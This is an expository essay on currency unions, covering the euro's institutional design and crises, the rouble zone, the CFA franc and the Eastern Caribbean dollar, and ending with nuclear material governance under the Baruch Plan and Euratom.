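Euro countries also gave up the option of borrowing from their own central banks. The EU treaty, in its 2020 text, forbids the ECB and the national central banks to lend to governments or buy bonds directly from them. Under the treaty, neither the EU nor any member state is liable for another member's debts. The ban does not cover buying government bonds from investors, and the ECB's later rescue plans depended on this exception.

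The treaties contain no procedure for leaving the euro while staying in the EU.

### Mundell's theory of currency areas

*A Theory of Optimum Currency Areas* (1961), by the Canadian economist Robert Mundell, gives the classic answer to the question of how large an area should share a currency. Mundell imagined demand shifting from the goods of one place, B, to those of another, A, causing unemployment in B and inflation in A. If they have separate currencies and a flexible exchange rate, B's currency falls, its goods become cheaper, and conditions improve in both places. If they share a currency, the central bank has to choose between creating money to reduce unemployment in B, which adds to inflation in A, and holding down prices in A, which raises unemployment in B.

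Workers could solve these problems by moving from region B to region A. Wages could also fall in B and rise in A, which would have the same effect as a change in the exchange rate, but Mundell assumed that wages cannot fall quickly without causing unemployment. He concluded that the best area for a currency is a region where workers and capital move easily.

Such a region may not match a country's borders. In Mundell's example, the east makes cars and the west produces lumber in both the United States and Canada. When demand shifts from cars to lumber, a flexible exchange rate between the American and Canadian dollars does not help, because each country contains a region that gains and a region that loses.

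Mundell saw that this reasoning, taken to its limit, implied a separate currency for every pocket of unemployment. He gave several reasons for having fewer currencies than that. Changing money is costly, and a single speculator can move the price of a very small currency. People in a small area also buy many imports, so they would notice prices rising after a devaluation and demand higher wages, which would cancel the devaluation's effect.

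*An Optimum Currency Area Odyssey* (Dellas and Tavlas, 2010) traces the theory of optimum currency areas to Mundell and to later papers by Ronald McKinnon (1963) and Peter Kenen (1969). Kenen added transfers. If regions share a large budget, a region in recession automatically pays less tax and receives more benefits. The developed theory holds that one monetary policy suits all members if the same shocks hit them at the same time, or if worker mobility, wage adjustments or transfers make up for the differences.

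The euro area does not meet these standards well. Differences in language and professional qualifications keep many workers in their home countries, and the EU's budget is only about 1% of its economy, compared with more than 20% for the American federal budget. Countries therefore have to adjust mostly through wages and prices, which is slow. A falling currency could make a country's exports 10% cheaper in weeks. Inside the euro, if the country's prices stay flat while prices elsewhere rise by 2% a year, the same change takes about five years, and its debts do not shrink in the meantime.

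Mundell considered it an open, empirical question whether Western Europe was suited to a common currency. He cited James Meade, who thought too few workers crossed borders for one to work, and Tibor Scitovsky, who expected one to make capital more mobile. Capital did become more mobile, but in the debt crisis that began in 2010 it left the countries that needed it.

### Borrowing in money a state cannot create

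The economist Paul De Grauwe argued in *The Governance of a Fragile Eurozone* (2011) that joining the euro makes a government vulnerable to investor panic because it then borrows in a currency it cannot create, like a developing country that borrows in dollars. He compared Spain with Britain, which had kept the pound. Spain's government debt was lower, at about 72% of GDP compared with about 89% in Britain, yet in early 2011 Spain had to pay about two percentage points more interest on ten-year bonds.

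De Grauwe explained the difference by tracing where the money goes when investors sell a government's bonds. If investors fear that Britain will default, they sell its bonds and receive pounds. Most then want another currency, so the pound falls until somebody is willing to buy it. The pounds stay in the British banking system, where they can be lent to the government, and the weaker currency helps exporters. As a last resort, the Bank of England can create money and buy the bonds.

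Investors who sell Spanish bonds receive euros, which they can put into German bonds. The money leaves Spain, which has no currency of its own that could fall and help its exporters, and the Spanish government cannot make the ECB buy its debt. Interest rates rise and the government has to cut spending during a recession, which reduces its tax revenue. Investors' fear of default therefore makes default more likely, and can bankrupt a government that could have paid the same debts if investors had trusted it.

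With debt at 72% of GDP, two extra percentage points of interest would eventually cost Spain 1.4% of GDP a year. But the higher rate applies only to new borrowing, so if a fifth of the debt falls due each year, the extra cost in the first year is about 0.3% of GDP. The more urgent danger is that a government cannot find buyers for its new bonds at a rate it can afford.

De Grauwe wanted the ECB to act as a lender of last resort in government bond markets, as central banks already do for commercial banks. Critics usually object that governments will borrow more carelessly if they expect a rescue, and that other members will share the losses.

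De Grauwe's comparison also leaves the cause uncertain, because investors may have had good reasons to worry about Spain that the debt figures did not reflect. Its housing boom had collapsed, a fifth of its workforce was unemployed, and many of its savings banks looked likely to need public money. A better test of his argument came in 2012, when the ECB promised, under some conditions, to act as he had recommended.

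### The promise of 2012

By 2011, government bond yields (the interest rates investors demand) in Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain had risen from about 2% to between 7% and 20%, according to NBER's *Quantifying the Impact of ECB Policies during the Debt Crisis*. Greek two-year yields reached 200% in 2012.

On 26 July 2012 Mario Draghi, the ECB's president, told an investment conference in London that, within its mandate, the bank was ready to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In *Verbatim of the remarks at the Global Investment Conference*, Draghi (2012) said that part of the extra yield on some countries' bonds came from a fear that countries would leave the euro. He argued that if this fear kept the ECB's interest-rate decisions from affecting borrowers in Madrid or Rome, dealing with it was part of monetary policy.

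The ECB published the details on 6 September in *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012). It would buy government bonds from investors, mainly bonds with one to three years left to run, with no limit set in advance on the amount. A government could benefit only if it was in a programme of the euro area's rescue funds and met the conditions. Even then, the Governing Council could decide whether to start, continue or stop buying.

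These terms tie monetary help to national budgets. The main rescue fund normally lends only if all its member governments agree, and its conditions can cover the taxes, pensions and labour rules that the treaties leave to each state. A government keeps these powers in full as long as it can borrow from investors.

In *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of OMT Announcements*, Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2014) measured how the promise affected bond yields. They looked at changes in yields on the days of three ECB announcements between July and September 2012 and on the days after, controlling for surprises in 151 kinds of economic data to separate the announcements from other news. Two-year yields in Italy and Spain fell by about two percentage points in total, and ten-year yields fell by about one. German and French yields hardly moved. They found no sign of a rebound when they extended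 the window to five days.

Almost two years later, no government had asked to use the programme. The fall in yields is strong evidence for De Grauwe's argument, because Italian and Spanish debts did not change much in those few days. A promise alone could lower yields that much only if fear had been a large part of them. Investors might instead have concluded that other members would now pay for any losses, but then German yields should probably have risen. Two of the three economists worked at the ECB, which had an interest in the result, but *ECB Policies Involving Government Bond Purchases* finds about the same fall in two-year yields and attributes another two points to the ECB's earlier purchases.

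### Greece in the summer of 2015

Since 2010 Greece had relied on loans from other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which required spending cuts and reforms in return. In January 2015 Greek voters elected a government led by Alexis Tsipras, who had promised to end the cuts. By June his talks with the lenders were failing, and the loan programme was due to expire at the end of the month.

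Meanwhile, savers were emptying their accounts, and the banks replaced the lost deposits with emergency loans from the Bank of Greece, the national central bank. The national central bank bears the risk of such loans, but the Governing Council can stop them by two-thirds of the votes cast if it finds that they interfere with the common policy. The council had 21 votes in 2015, and the Greek governor had at most one of them.

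- *27 June.* Tsipras has just called a referendum on the lenders' proposals. The euro area's finance ministers refuse to extend the loan programme.
- *28 June.* The ECB freezes the ceiling on emergency loans at the level of 26 June, according to the ECB's *ELA to Greek banks maintained at its current level* (2015). The Greek government closes the banks until 6 July and limits cash withdrawals to €60 per card per day.
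- *30 June.* The programme expires, and Greece misses a payment of about €1.5 billion to the IMF.
- *5 July.* About 61% of voters reject the proposals.
- *6 July.* The ECB keeps the ceiling and changes the "haircuts" on the banks' collateral, as the ECB's *ELA to Greek banks maintained* (2015) sets out. A haircut is the part of an asset's value that the lender ignores. With a haircut of 40%, assets worth €100 secure a loan of €60.
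- *7 July.* Tsipras promises the other euro leaders that he will request a new programme with strict conditions. They give him until 9 July to send detailed proposals, according to the European Union.
- *13 July.* After talks through the night, the leaders agree to negotiate a new programme. Greece has to pass tax and pension laws within days and place state assets in a privatisation fund. The statement of the Euro Summit (2015) also commits it to seek further IMF support.
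- *16 July.* Once the Greek parliament has passed the first laws, the ECB raises the ceiling by €900 million.
- *20 July.* The banks reopen. People can now withdraw €60 a day or €420 a week, according to Reed Smith (2015), a law firm.

The weekly limit was seven times the daily one, so Greeks could queue less often but not withdraw more money. The last restrictions did not end until 2019.

The two sides disagreed about who had closed the banks. In its decree, the government blamed the finance ministers' refusal to extend the loans, according to *Greek banks shut until July 6*. In *Greece shutters its banks after the ECB turns off the taps*, Smith (2015) attributes the closure to the ECB's decision. Legally, the Greek government closed them, but it had little choice because, with a fixed ceiling and savers still withdrawing cash, the banks would soon have run out.

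#### The levers Athens had

The referendum strengthened Tsipras at home but did not oblige anyone to lend to Greece. The other 18 euro area governments answered to their own voters, many of whom opposed further loans.

Greece could also stop paying its debts, and it left the IMF unpaid for three weeks. A wider default would have hurt its own banks first. Much of their collateral depended on the Greek state's credit, so the collateral would have lost value and the banks could have borrowed less from the Bank of Greece.

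Yanis Varoufakis, the finance minister until 6 July, had prepared for a parallel payment system based on tax accounts. The government could have used it to pay pensions and suppliers in promises of future euros. But only euro banknotes are legal tender, so shops could have refused the promises or accepted them at a discount. Many people would have seen them as the first step out of the euro, which would have accelerated the run on the banks.

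Leaving the euro would have restored Greece's power to create money. But a new currency takes months to introduce and would probably have lost value quickly, along with any savings converted into it. Debts to foreign governments would have remained in euros. The threat of exit had also weakened since 2010, because official lenders had replaced foreign banks as the main holders of Greek debt and the promise of 2012 helped to protect Italy and Spain.

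The withdrawal limits were the only measure that worked. Deposits stabilised from August until the end of the year, according to Yale New Bagehot's *Bank Holidays & Fund Suspensions*. The Irish Times' *Greek capital controls* notes that the limits did not apply to foreign cards, which spared tourists. But the limits only gave the government time. It still needed new loans, and to get them it had to accept terms similar to those voters had just rejected.

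Varoufakis saw the outcome as a surrender. The leaders' statement calls for Greek "ownership" of the reforms, and in *The Euro Summit Statement on Greece* Varoufakis notes that his former colleagues had to declare their defection to the lenders' way of thinking. In the ECB's defence, it can allow emergency loans only against sufficient collateral, and the value of Greek collateral was falling. It also left the existing loans in place, when withdrawing them would have brought down the banks at once. But the ECB was not neutral, because the referendum was about proposals from the European Commission, the IMF and the ECB itself, according to Reed Smith's *Greek government imposes capital controls* (2015). Greeks voted on those proposals while their banks were shut. The freeze seems defensible as a banking decision, but an institution with a stake in the talks should not have had to make it.

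### Deficit rules without fines

Euro countries have to keep their annual budget deficits within 3% of GDP, and their debt below 60% of GDP or falling towards that level. These limits are meant to keep one government's borrowing from becoming a problem for the rest. The *Treaty on Stability, Coordination and Governance in the Economic and Monetary Union* repeats both limits.

To enforce the deficit rules, the Commission first reports on a country's deficit, and the Council, where the finance ministers sit, decides whether it is excessive. If it is, the ministers recommend a correction, give formal notice if the country fails to act, and can finally impose a fine. The country concerned has no vote on these measures, but other countries that are breaking the rules do. The Commission can take a government to court for breaking most other EU laws, but the treaty bars it from doing so during these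 steps.

In November 2003 France and Germany were both over the 3% deficit limit for the second year running, and the Commission asked the ministers to give them formal notice. Each of the two could vote on the other's case. The proposals failed to win a qualified majority, and the ministers suspended the procedure. The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the Court of Justice annulled the suspension because the treaty did not allow the ministers to invent their own procedure. The court did not, however, order them to vote for the Commission's proposals. In 2005 the governments relaxed the rules.

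After the debt crisis, the EU tried to make fines harder to avoid. Under a reform package that took effect in December 2011, a fine proposed by the Commission stands unless a qualified majority of ministers votes against it. But the Commission still has to propose the fine. In 2016 the ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough about their deficits, but the Commission recommended fines of zero and the ministers agreed.

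Fines are a poor tool here because they increase the deficit. They also set governments against each other when most expect to need leniency at some point. In June 2021, after the pandemic had forced governments to borrow heavily, the Commission prepared a compliance report on every EU country except Romania, which was already under the procedure, according to the Commission's *Most recent decisions and updates*.

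Creditors have limited national budgets far more than the EU's deficit procedure has. France and Germany could ignore the finance ministers' deadline for cutting their deficits in 2003 because they could borrow cheaply. Greece could not borrow at all in 2015 and had to change its taxes and pensions within days.

### Large banks and small ones

National authorities supervised all euro area banks until the debt crisis. Draghi complained in his London speech that they had told their banks to keep money at home, which stopped it from flowing to banks in other countries. Each supervisor might have been right about its own banks, he said, but "collectively they have been wrong".

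The treaty allowed the governments to give the ECB specific supervisory tasks by a unanimous vote, and they did so in 2013. Since November 2014 the ECB has directly supervised banks with more than €30 billion in assets, along with some smaller ones that are very important to their home country. These banks, a little over 110 in total, hold about four-fifths of the sector's assets. National authorities supervise roughly 2,000 others.

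National officials help supervise both large and small banks. Every national authority has a seat on the ECB's Supervisory Board, alongside a chair, a vice-chair and four ECB representatives, according to legalblog.ie's *The European Central Bank (ECB)*. The teams that examine large banks include national staff. The ECB also issues general instructions for supervising small banks, grants and withdraws the licences of all banks, and can take over supervision of any small bank.

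L-Bank, a German development bank, challenged its supervision by the ECB. It had more than €30 billion in assets but argued that German authorities could supervise it perfectly well because it was a low-risk public institution. The Court of Justice rejected this argument in 2019, ruling that a bank could escape ECB supervision only by showing that national supervision would serve the system's purposes better, not just equally well. In the same year, however, a change in EU banking law gave L-Bank and similar German institutions an exemption that Germany's government had negotiated.

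A size threshold is simple and matches the main reason for central supervision, which is that a large bank's failure is more likely to harm other countries. It works less well when many small banks take the same risk, as Spanish savings banks did with property loans. The ECB can partly address this by taking over their supervision, if it notices the risk in time. Another weakness is that deposit insurance remains national, so if a bank supervised by the ECB fails, its home country's insurance fund may have to compensate savers for the ECB's mistakes.

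### Germany's constitutional court

The ECB began buying government bonds on a large scale in 2015 to raise inflation, which was too low. This programme was separate from the promise of 2012 and did not require governments to accept conditions. By 2020 the ECB and the national central banks had bought more than €2 trillion of bonds. A group of Germans sued, arguing that the ECB had exceeded its powers. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the programme in December 2018.

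On 5 May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow that judgment. It held that the Court of Justice had not properly checked whether the ECB had weighed the programme's side effects, such as those on savers and house prices. It therefore concluded that both institutions had exceeded the powers Germany had given the EU. It did not find that the ECB was illegally financing governments, but it ordered the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, to stop taking part after three months unless the ECB showed that the purchases were proportionate.

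The Bundesbank now faced contradictory duties. The ECB's statute requires national central banks to follow the ECB's instructions, while German law requires German institutions to obey the constitutional court. The order also threatened the whole programme, because the Bundesbank made about a quarter of the purchases.

The ECB did not accept that a national court could judge it, but it let the Bundesbank give internal documents to the German government and parliament. In July 2020 the parliament declared itself satisfied. The purchases continued throughout. In 2021 the European Commission opened legal proceedings against Germany over the ruling, then dropped them after the German government formally recognised the primacy of EU law.

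The German judges had a serious argument. Member states gave the EU limited powers, and if only an EU court may decide where the limits are, the EU could extend its powers without their consent. But a common monetary policy could not survive if 21 national courts each used this argument to withdraw their country's central bank from it. The rulings would also carry unequal weight, because the same order from a Maltese court would remove only a tiny fraction of the purchases, and the ECB could carry on without them.

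## The rouble zone, the CFA franc and the Eastern Caribbean dollar

Germany and France have more influence in the euro area than Malta, but neither could run it or pay for it alone. Some other currency unions have been more lopsided. Russia dominated the rouble zone, which broke up less than two years after the Soviet Union did. France guarantees the CFA franc, the currency of 14 African countries. By contrast, the eight members of the Eastern Caribbean dollar union are all small, and the currency's exchange rate against the US dollar has not changed since 1976.

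### The rouble zone

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, all 15 republics kept using the rouble, since none could introduce a new currency immediately. Each had already turned the local branch of the Soviet state bank into its own central bank.

As Granville explains in *Lessons from the Collapse of the Ruble Zone* (2016), these banks inherited two kinds of money. Households used cash, while state enterprises paid each other in non-cash roubles, which existed only as entries in bank accounts. Only Russia could print notes, because all the printing works were on its territory, but any of the 15 central banks could create non-cash roubles by lending. According to the encyclopedia entry *Ruble Zone*, enterprises spent this credit on goods from other republics, mainly Russia. A republic could therefore pay for its trade deficit with money it had just created.

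#### The incentive to create credit

Suppose a republic has 5% of the zone's economy and its central bank creates 100 roubles of credit, which its enterprises can spend on goods. The extra money raises prices throughout the zone, so everyone's roubles buy slightly less. If these losses add up to 100 roubles and fall on members in proportion to the size of their economies, the republic bears 5 roubles of the loss and the other members bear 95.

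Now suppose the zone has 20 members of this size, each of which has to decide whether to create 100 of credit. The net result for one of them depends on what the other 19 do:

| | The others create nothing | The others create 100 each |
|---|---|---|
| It creates nothing | 0 | −95 |
| It creates 100 | +95 | 0 |

Creating credit leaves the republic better off by 95 in both cases. But if all 20 members do it, none of them gains, and they all suffer the inflation.

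A large member gains less from creating credit. A member with 60% of the economy, roughly Russia's share of the Soviet total, would gain only 40 from creating 100 of credit and would lose 60 whenever the others created 100, so Russia had the most to gain from a limit on credit creation.

#### Attempts at a limit

In January 1992 Russia's central bank opened an account for each of the other central banks, with a limit on overdrafts. The others ignored the limits, and Russia had no way to enforce them. On 12 June, without consulting Russia, Ukraine roughly doubled its money supply to clear debts between its enterprises.

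Russia's central bank responded with a stricter rule from 1 July, accepting payments from another republic only up to the amount in that republic's account. Non-cash roubles from different republics then began to trade at different prices, so in practice enterprises no longer had a single currency.

This should have largely ended the free-riding, because a republic that created too much credit would now mainly raise its own prices. But Russia's central bank then lent the other republics the roubles they lacked. The stock of these loans grew from 325 billion roubles in June 1992 to 1,545 billion in December. That increase was almost six times what the Russian government had agreed with the IMF. Ukraine received 56% of the loans.

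The central bank's new chairman, Viktor Gerashchenko, wanted to preserve trade with the other republics. Industrial employers had a strong lobby in the parliament he answered to, and many of their customers could not pay without Russia's loans. Dabrowski (2016), in *Post-Communist Transition and Monetary Disintegration*, puts the cost to Russia in 1992 at 8.4% of GDP in credits and another 2% in banknotes. Free-riding explains the first half of 1992 well, but in the second half Russia was financing its neighbours partly by choice.

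#### Inflation and break-up

The zone was not the only cause of inflation. Russian consumer prices had already risen by at least 245% in January 1992, when the government freed them and people tried to spend savings left over from years of shortages. But the common currency made it much harder for any member to bring inflation down. Dabrowski's figures for 1993 show how differently the countries fared:

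| Country | Full separation from the zone | Price rise during 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Latvia | July 1992 | 35% |
| Ukraine | November 1992 | 10,155% |
| Kyrgyzstan | May 1993 | 930% |
| Kazakhstan | November 1993 | 2,165% |
| Armenia | November 1993 | 10,896% |
| Russia | kept the rouble | 840% |

Dabrowski concludes that countries that left the rouble zone early suffered less if they managed their new money prudently. Ukraine left a year before Kazakhstan but had far higher inflation because its own central bank kept creating money. Armenia's inflation figure also reflects a war.

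Boris Fyodorov, who became Russia's finance minister at the end of 1992, set out to stop the credits. In late July 1993 the central bank exchanged old rouble notes for new ones, but only inside Russia. People elsewhere held notes that Russia no longer accepted, so they had good reason to spend them quickly in any republic that still did. By mid-December every remaining member except Tajikistan had introduced its own currency.

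Some governments still wanted a common rouble, partly because they hoped for cheap Russian energy. In September 1993 Russia and five other states agreed on a new zone in which Russia would set the money supply, interest rates and limits on budget deficits. The zone never came into being, and within three months Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Armenia had left the rouble. Dabrowski attributes this largely to their reluctance to give up sovereignty they had just gained.

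The IMF had earlier drafted a plan that would have given every central bank a say in credit policy. The IMF's role is still disputed. Granville thinks that the IMF and Western governments supported the zone for poor economic reasons, such as protecting Soviet trade links that made little sense at market prices. Odling-Smee and Pastor Campos, two IMF economists, reply in *The IMF and the Ruble Area, 1991-1993* (2001) that IMF staff set out the advantages and disadvantages of each option from the beginning. A shared vote would not have solved the main problem, because the 14 republics that received Russian credit could have outvoted Russia if each country had one vote.

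### The CFA franc

The countries that use the CFA franc belong to two currency unions, one in West Africa and one in Central Africa, as Simo notes in *Tales of a (Not So) Great Sea Serpent* (2022). The West African union has eight members, including Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal. France guarantees that people can exchange CFA francs for euros at a fixed rate. The union's central bank normally pays out the euros from its own reserves, and the French Treasury supplies more if these run out.

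In return, until recently, the West African central bank had to keep at least half of its foreign reserves on deposit with the French Treasury. France also appointed representatives to the central bank's board, its monetary policy committee and the union's banking commission, according to Clifford Chance's *Reform of the CFA franc in West Africa* (2020).

#### The halving of 1994

In the late 1980s the prices of cocoa, coffee and other African exports fell, while the CFA franc rose with the French franc. Exporters struggled and reserves ran down. FXStreet's *Birth of the eco* (2020) reports that the West African union has used the French guarantee only once, just before the devaluation.

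In January 1994 the price of a French franc rose from 50 CFA francs to 100. A machine priced at 10,000 French francs now cost an African buyer 1 million CFA francs instead of 500,000. A cocoa exporter paid in French francs received twice as much local money. Today's rate of 655.957 CFA francs to the euro follows from the 1994 change, because one euro replaced 6.55957 French francs.

The leaders of the African member states announced the devaluation in Dakar on 11 January, after a meeting with the head of the IMF and a French minister. Formally the decision was theirs, but several had resisted it for years. France had forced them to decide in September 1993 by making further budget aid depend on an agreement with the IMF, which favoured devaluation. The guarantee had let people exchange CFA francs at the official rate, but it did not oblige France to defend that rate forever.

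#### The reform of 2019

On 21 December 2019 France and the West African members signed a new agreement. It does not cover the Central African union.

| | Before | Under the new agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign reserves | At least half on deposit with the French Treasury | The central bank decides where to invest them |
| French representatives | On three governing bodies | None, unless the central bank might need the guarantee |
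| Exchange rate | 655.957 per euro | The same |
| French guarantee | Unlimited | The same |
| Name | CFA franc | Eco, once the members introduce it |

Banque de France's *A guarantee of stability* describes the exception that lets French representatives return to the central bank's governing bodies when reserves are running low, which is when the most difficult decisions arise. The Banque de France also notes that changing the guarantee or the euro peg, or admitting a new country, requires a decision by the Council of the European Union, on which the African governments have no seat.

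The new name is not yet in use. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), a larger bloc that includes Nigeria and Ghana, wants it for its own single currency. AllAfrica's *West Africa* (2026) lists missed launch dates in 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2020. In July 2026 the bloc's leaders confirmed a launch in 2027, but only for countries that meet conditions such as single-digit inflation and a budget deficit of at most 4% of GDP.

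The leaders did not explain in their communiqué how the CFA countries would join, according to allAfrica's *Afrique de l'Ouest* (2026). Three of the eight, Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, left ECOWAS in January 2025, as Benin Web TV's *ECOWAS* (2026) notes. If the other five adopted the eco in 2027, they would split the existing union. All eight still use the CFA franc.

#### For and against the guarantee

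The main benefit is low inflation. In 2022, when food and fuel prices rose worldwide, inflation averaged about 7% in the West African union. In neighbouring Ghana, which has its own currency, it ended the year above 50%. Ghana was also in a debt crisis, so the guarantee does not explain the whole difference, but a government that cannot make its central bank print money is less likely to get into one. The head of the IMF (2019) praised the reform for keeping the fixed rate and the guarantee.

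The peg also protects borrowers. BNP Paribas' *Eco Emerging* puts external debt at 70% of the West African members' total debt. If the currency lost half its value again, a total debt of 100 would rise to 170 in local currency, because the external part would double from 70 to 140. The bank also doubts that the union's economies are diversified enough to benefit from a weaker currency.

Critics consider the CFA franc a remnant of colonial rule. The reform dealt with its most visible features, the deposits in Paris and the permanent French seats, but the economic dependence remains. The West African central bank cannot move its interest rates far from the ECB's without putting pressure on its reserves, and the ECB sets its rates for conditions in Europe. A strong euro can hurt African exporters much as the strong French franc did before 1994. The members' presidents nevertheless chose to keep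 the arrangement. Alassane Ouattara of Côte d'Ivoire said it would attract private investment and create jobs, according to a news report republished by Orishas Finance.

The CFA franc countries could probably keep inflation low without France's guarantee if their central banks held enough reserves and did not lend to governments. They would have to bear the cost of a bad year themselves, and investors might doubt their commitment at first. The Eastern Caribbean has run a similar peg without an outside guarantor for half a century.

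### The Eastern Caribbean dollar

The union consists of six independent states (Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Grenada, St Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and St Vincent and the Grenadines) and two British territories, Anguilla and Montserrat. On 7 July 1976 their governments fixed the exchange rate at 2.70 Eastern Caribbean dollars (EC$) to the US dollar. According to Discover Montserrat's *ECCB Marks 50 years of EC Dollar's Fixed Exchange Rate* (2026), the rate has not changed since.

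The rules come from a treaty of 1983, which the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank (2016) has published with later amendments. A Monetary Council of eight finance ministers, with one vote each, gives the central bank binding directives on monetary policy. Most decisions need a simple majority. Politicians thus have far more influence than in the euro area, but the treaty restricts what they can do with it:

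- *Exchange rate.* A change requires the unanimous agreement of the council and of the bank's board, on which every government has a director. Montserrat, with a few thousand inhabitants, can block a devaluation.
- *Reserves.* The bank must hold foreign reserves worth at least 60% of the currency in circulation and its other demand liabilities, mainly commercial banks' deposits. Only a unanimous council can change this percentage.
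- *Loans to governments.* Short-term advances may not exceed 5% of a government's average annual revenue, and the bank's holdings of its treasury bills may not exceed 10%. A government with EC$1 billion in revenue could thus obtain EC$150 million in these two ways. The bank can also buy longer-term bonds, within a separate limit.

The limits on loans are the weakest of these rules, because the council reviews them every year and can raise them, even for a single government. The reserve rule is harder to avoid. In July 2026 the bank's reserves were EC$5.9 billion, or 97.6% of the liabilities they have to cover, according to the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank's *Communiqué of the 113th Meeting of the Monetary Council* (2026). The liabilities were therefore about EC$6 billion and the minimum reserve about EC$3.6 billion. If the bank created credit for governments and they spent all of it on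 imports, importers would exchange the new money for US dollars, and reserves would fall by the same amount. The bank could create roughly EC$2.3 billion this way before it reached the minimum and had to stop.

#### Why it has lasted

The council attributes the peg's survival to prudent monetary and fiscal policies. The claim about monetary policy is convincing. Monetary Frameworks' *East Caribbean Currency Union* notes that since 1983 the central bank has been able to lend more to governments than its predecessor could, but has used this power sparingly.

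The Eastern Caribbean union's fiscal discipline is doubtful. The IMF's *Eastern Caribbean Currency Union 2026 Discussion on Common Policies of Member Countries* (2026) puts public debt at about 75% of GDP and projects that only about half of the members will reach the target of 60% by 2035. Governments have borrowed heavily, but mostly from lenders other than their central bank, so the debt has not created new money that would drain the reserves.

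The peg also suits these economies. Visitors' spending equals about 40% of GDP, and the islands import much of what they consume. A devaluation would raise prices almost at once, but hotels that are already nearly full could not take many more guests. The members therefore have little reason to want a different exchange rate.

The union has probably also benefited from the departure of larger economies, which left no member big enough to dictate policy or finance the rest. According to doc.surf's *Eastern Caribbean Central Bank*, Trinidad and Tobago left a predecessor of the union in 1964, British Guiana in 1966 and Barbados in 1972. The union is still vulnerable to some shocks. Its reserves cover only about four months of imports, and its members depend on foreign investment, tourism and the sale of citizenships, all of which could fall together.

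### Entry, votes, credit and exit

| | Rouble zone | CFA franc (West Africa) | Eastern Caribbean dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Inherited from the Soviet Union | Needs the members' agreement and an EU decision | Two-thirds vote of the council |
| Voting | No working joint body | African members; France too until the reform | One vote per member, with unanimity on the peg and the reserve minimum |
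| Limit on credit | Overdraft limits that Russia could not enforce, then account balances that it topped up with loans | The need to protect reserves, with French help if they run out | Minimum reserves and caps on loans to governments |
| Exit | No agreed procedure | Possible; Mali left in 1962 and returned in 1984 | 12 months' notice |

In both unions with a dominant country, that country changed the terms when the cost became too high. Russia withdrew the old notes, and France made its aid conditional on an agreement with the IMF. The smaller members could not vote down either decision. A formal vote would have protected them only if it had also bound the dominant country to keep paying, which neither Russia nor France was likely to accept.

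The Eastern Caribbean avoids this problem because its members do not depend on one of their own for money. But this also means that nobody outside the union is obliged to rescue them if the reserves run out. The treaty makes the governments jointly responsible for a shortfall in the central bank's assets, but a hurricane or a collapse in tourism could hit several of them in the same year.

The Eastern Caribbean treaty, unlike those behind the euro, also sets out how a member can give up the common currency. A government that gives notice has a year to prepare and can change its mind before the withdrawal takes effect. Within three months of the notice, the council settles what the government owes and its share of the bank's general reserve. The government remains liable for obligations it took on as a member, including any debt to the common bank.

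## Nuclear material under Euratom and international inspection

A country that leaves a nuclear agreement can keep uranium, plutonium and the knowledge of how to make more, so the other members have much more to fear than when a country leaves a currency union. Governments have tried common ownership of this material through Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community), joint production through the company Urenco, and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

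Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise this share to 3–5% for most power reactors and to about 90% for weapons. Reprocessing plants chemically separate the plutonium that forms in reactor fuel. Both kinds of plant can supply power stations or a weapons programme.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspections alone would not stop other countries from building them, because if governments could lawfully run enrichment plants, inspectors would have to work out what each government intended to do with the uranium. Any national plant would be a clear violation if only an international authority could run them.

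Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American proposal to the United Nations that June. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mining onwards, and license and inspect the rest. Baruch added that violators must face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

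The Soviet Union objected to both the order of these steps and the voting. It would have had to open its territory to foreign inspectors while the Americans still had their weapons. American allies would probably have had a majority in the authority, which could have decided what the Soviet nuclear industry was allowed to build. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which a treaty would first ban nuclear weapons and states would destroy existing ones within three months. The United States refused to disarm before there was a reliable way to check on others.

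In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Stalin already had a weapons programme, which tested its first bomb in 1949, and he might have rejected any plan that stopped it. But even a government without one would have had reason to distrust a plan that let one country keep its nuclear weapons during the transition.

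### Euratom owns the fuel, but companies use it

Six European countries founded Euratom in 1957, and all 27 EU members now belong to it. Under Article 86 of its treaty (European Union, *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, 2016), Euratom owns all "special fissile materials" that are subject to its safeguards, or checks against misuse. These materials are mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, so Euratom legally owns the fuel in a French power station.

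Article 87 removes most of the practical effect of Euratom's ownership. Whoever properly acquires the material has an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to rules on matters such as safeguards and safety, and takes any gain or loss in its value. Britain's departure showed how little Euratom's ownership mattered in practice. At the end of 2020, ownership of the material in Britain passed to the companies and public bodies that already had the right to use it, and the power stations kept using the same fuel.

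The supply rules also look stronger in the treaty than they are in practice. Article 52 gives the Euratom Supply Agency an option to buy material produced in the member states and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts. The founders feared a uranium shortage and wanted all users to have equal access. But uranium proved plentiful, and since 1960 the Agency has let buyers and sellers negotiate directly and send it the contract to sign. France went further and made contracts without the Agency, arguing that the supply rules had lapsed. The Court of Justice ruled in 1971 that they were still in force.

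The Agency can still use its signature to control imports. In the 1990s a German power company, Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems, arranged to buy uranium from the former Soviet Union. The Agency signed the contract only on condition that the uranium came from elsewhere, because it wanted to limit Europe's dependence on that region. The Court of Justice upheld the decision in 1999.

Euratom's authority is most direct in safeguards. The European Commission's inspectors can enter civil nuclear sites and check their records. If a company breaks the rules, the Commission can withdraw its nuclear material or put the company under outside management for up to four months. In 1990 it put Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a German fuel manufacturer, under outside management after the company shipped enriched uranium from its plant to the United States without declaring it.

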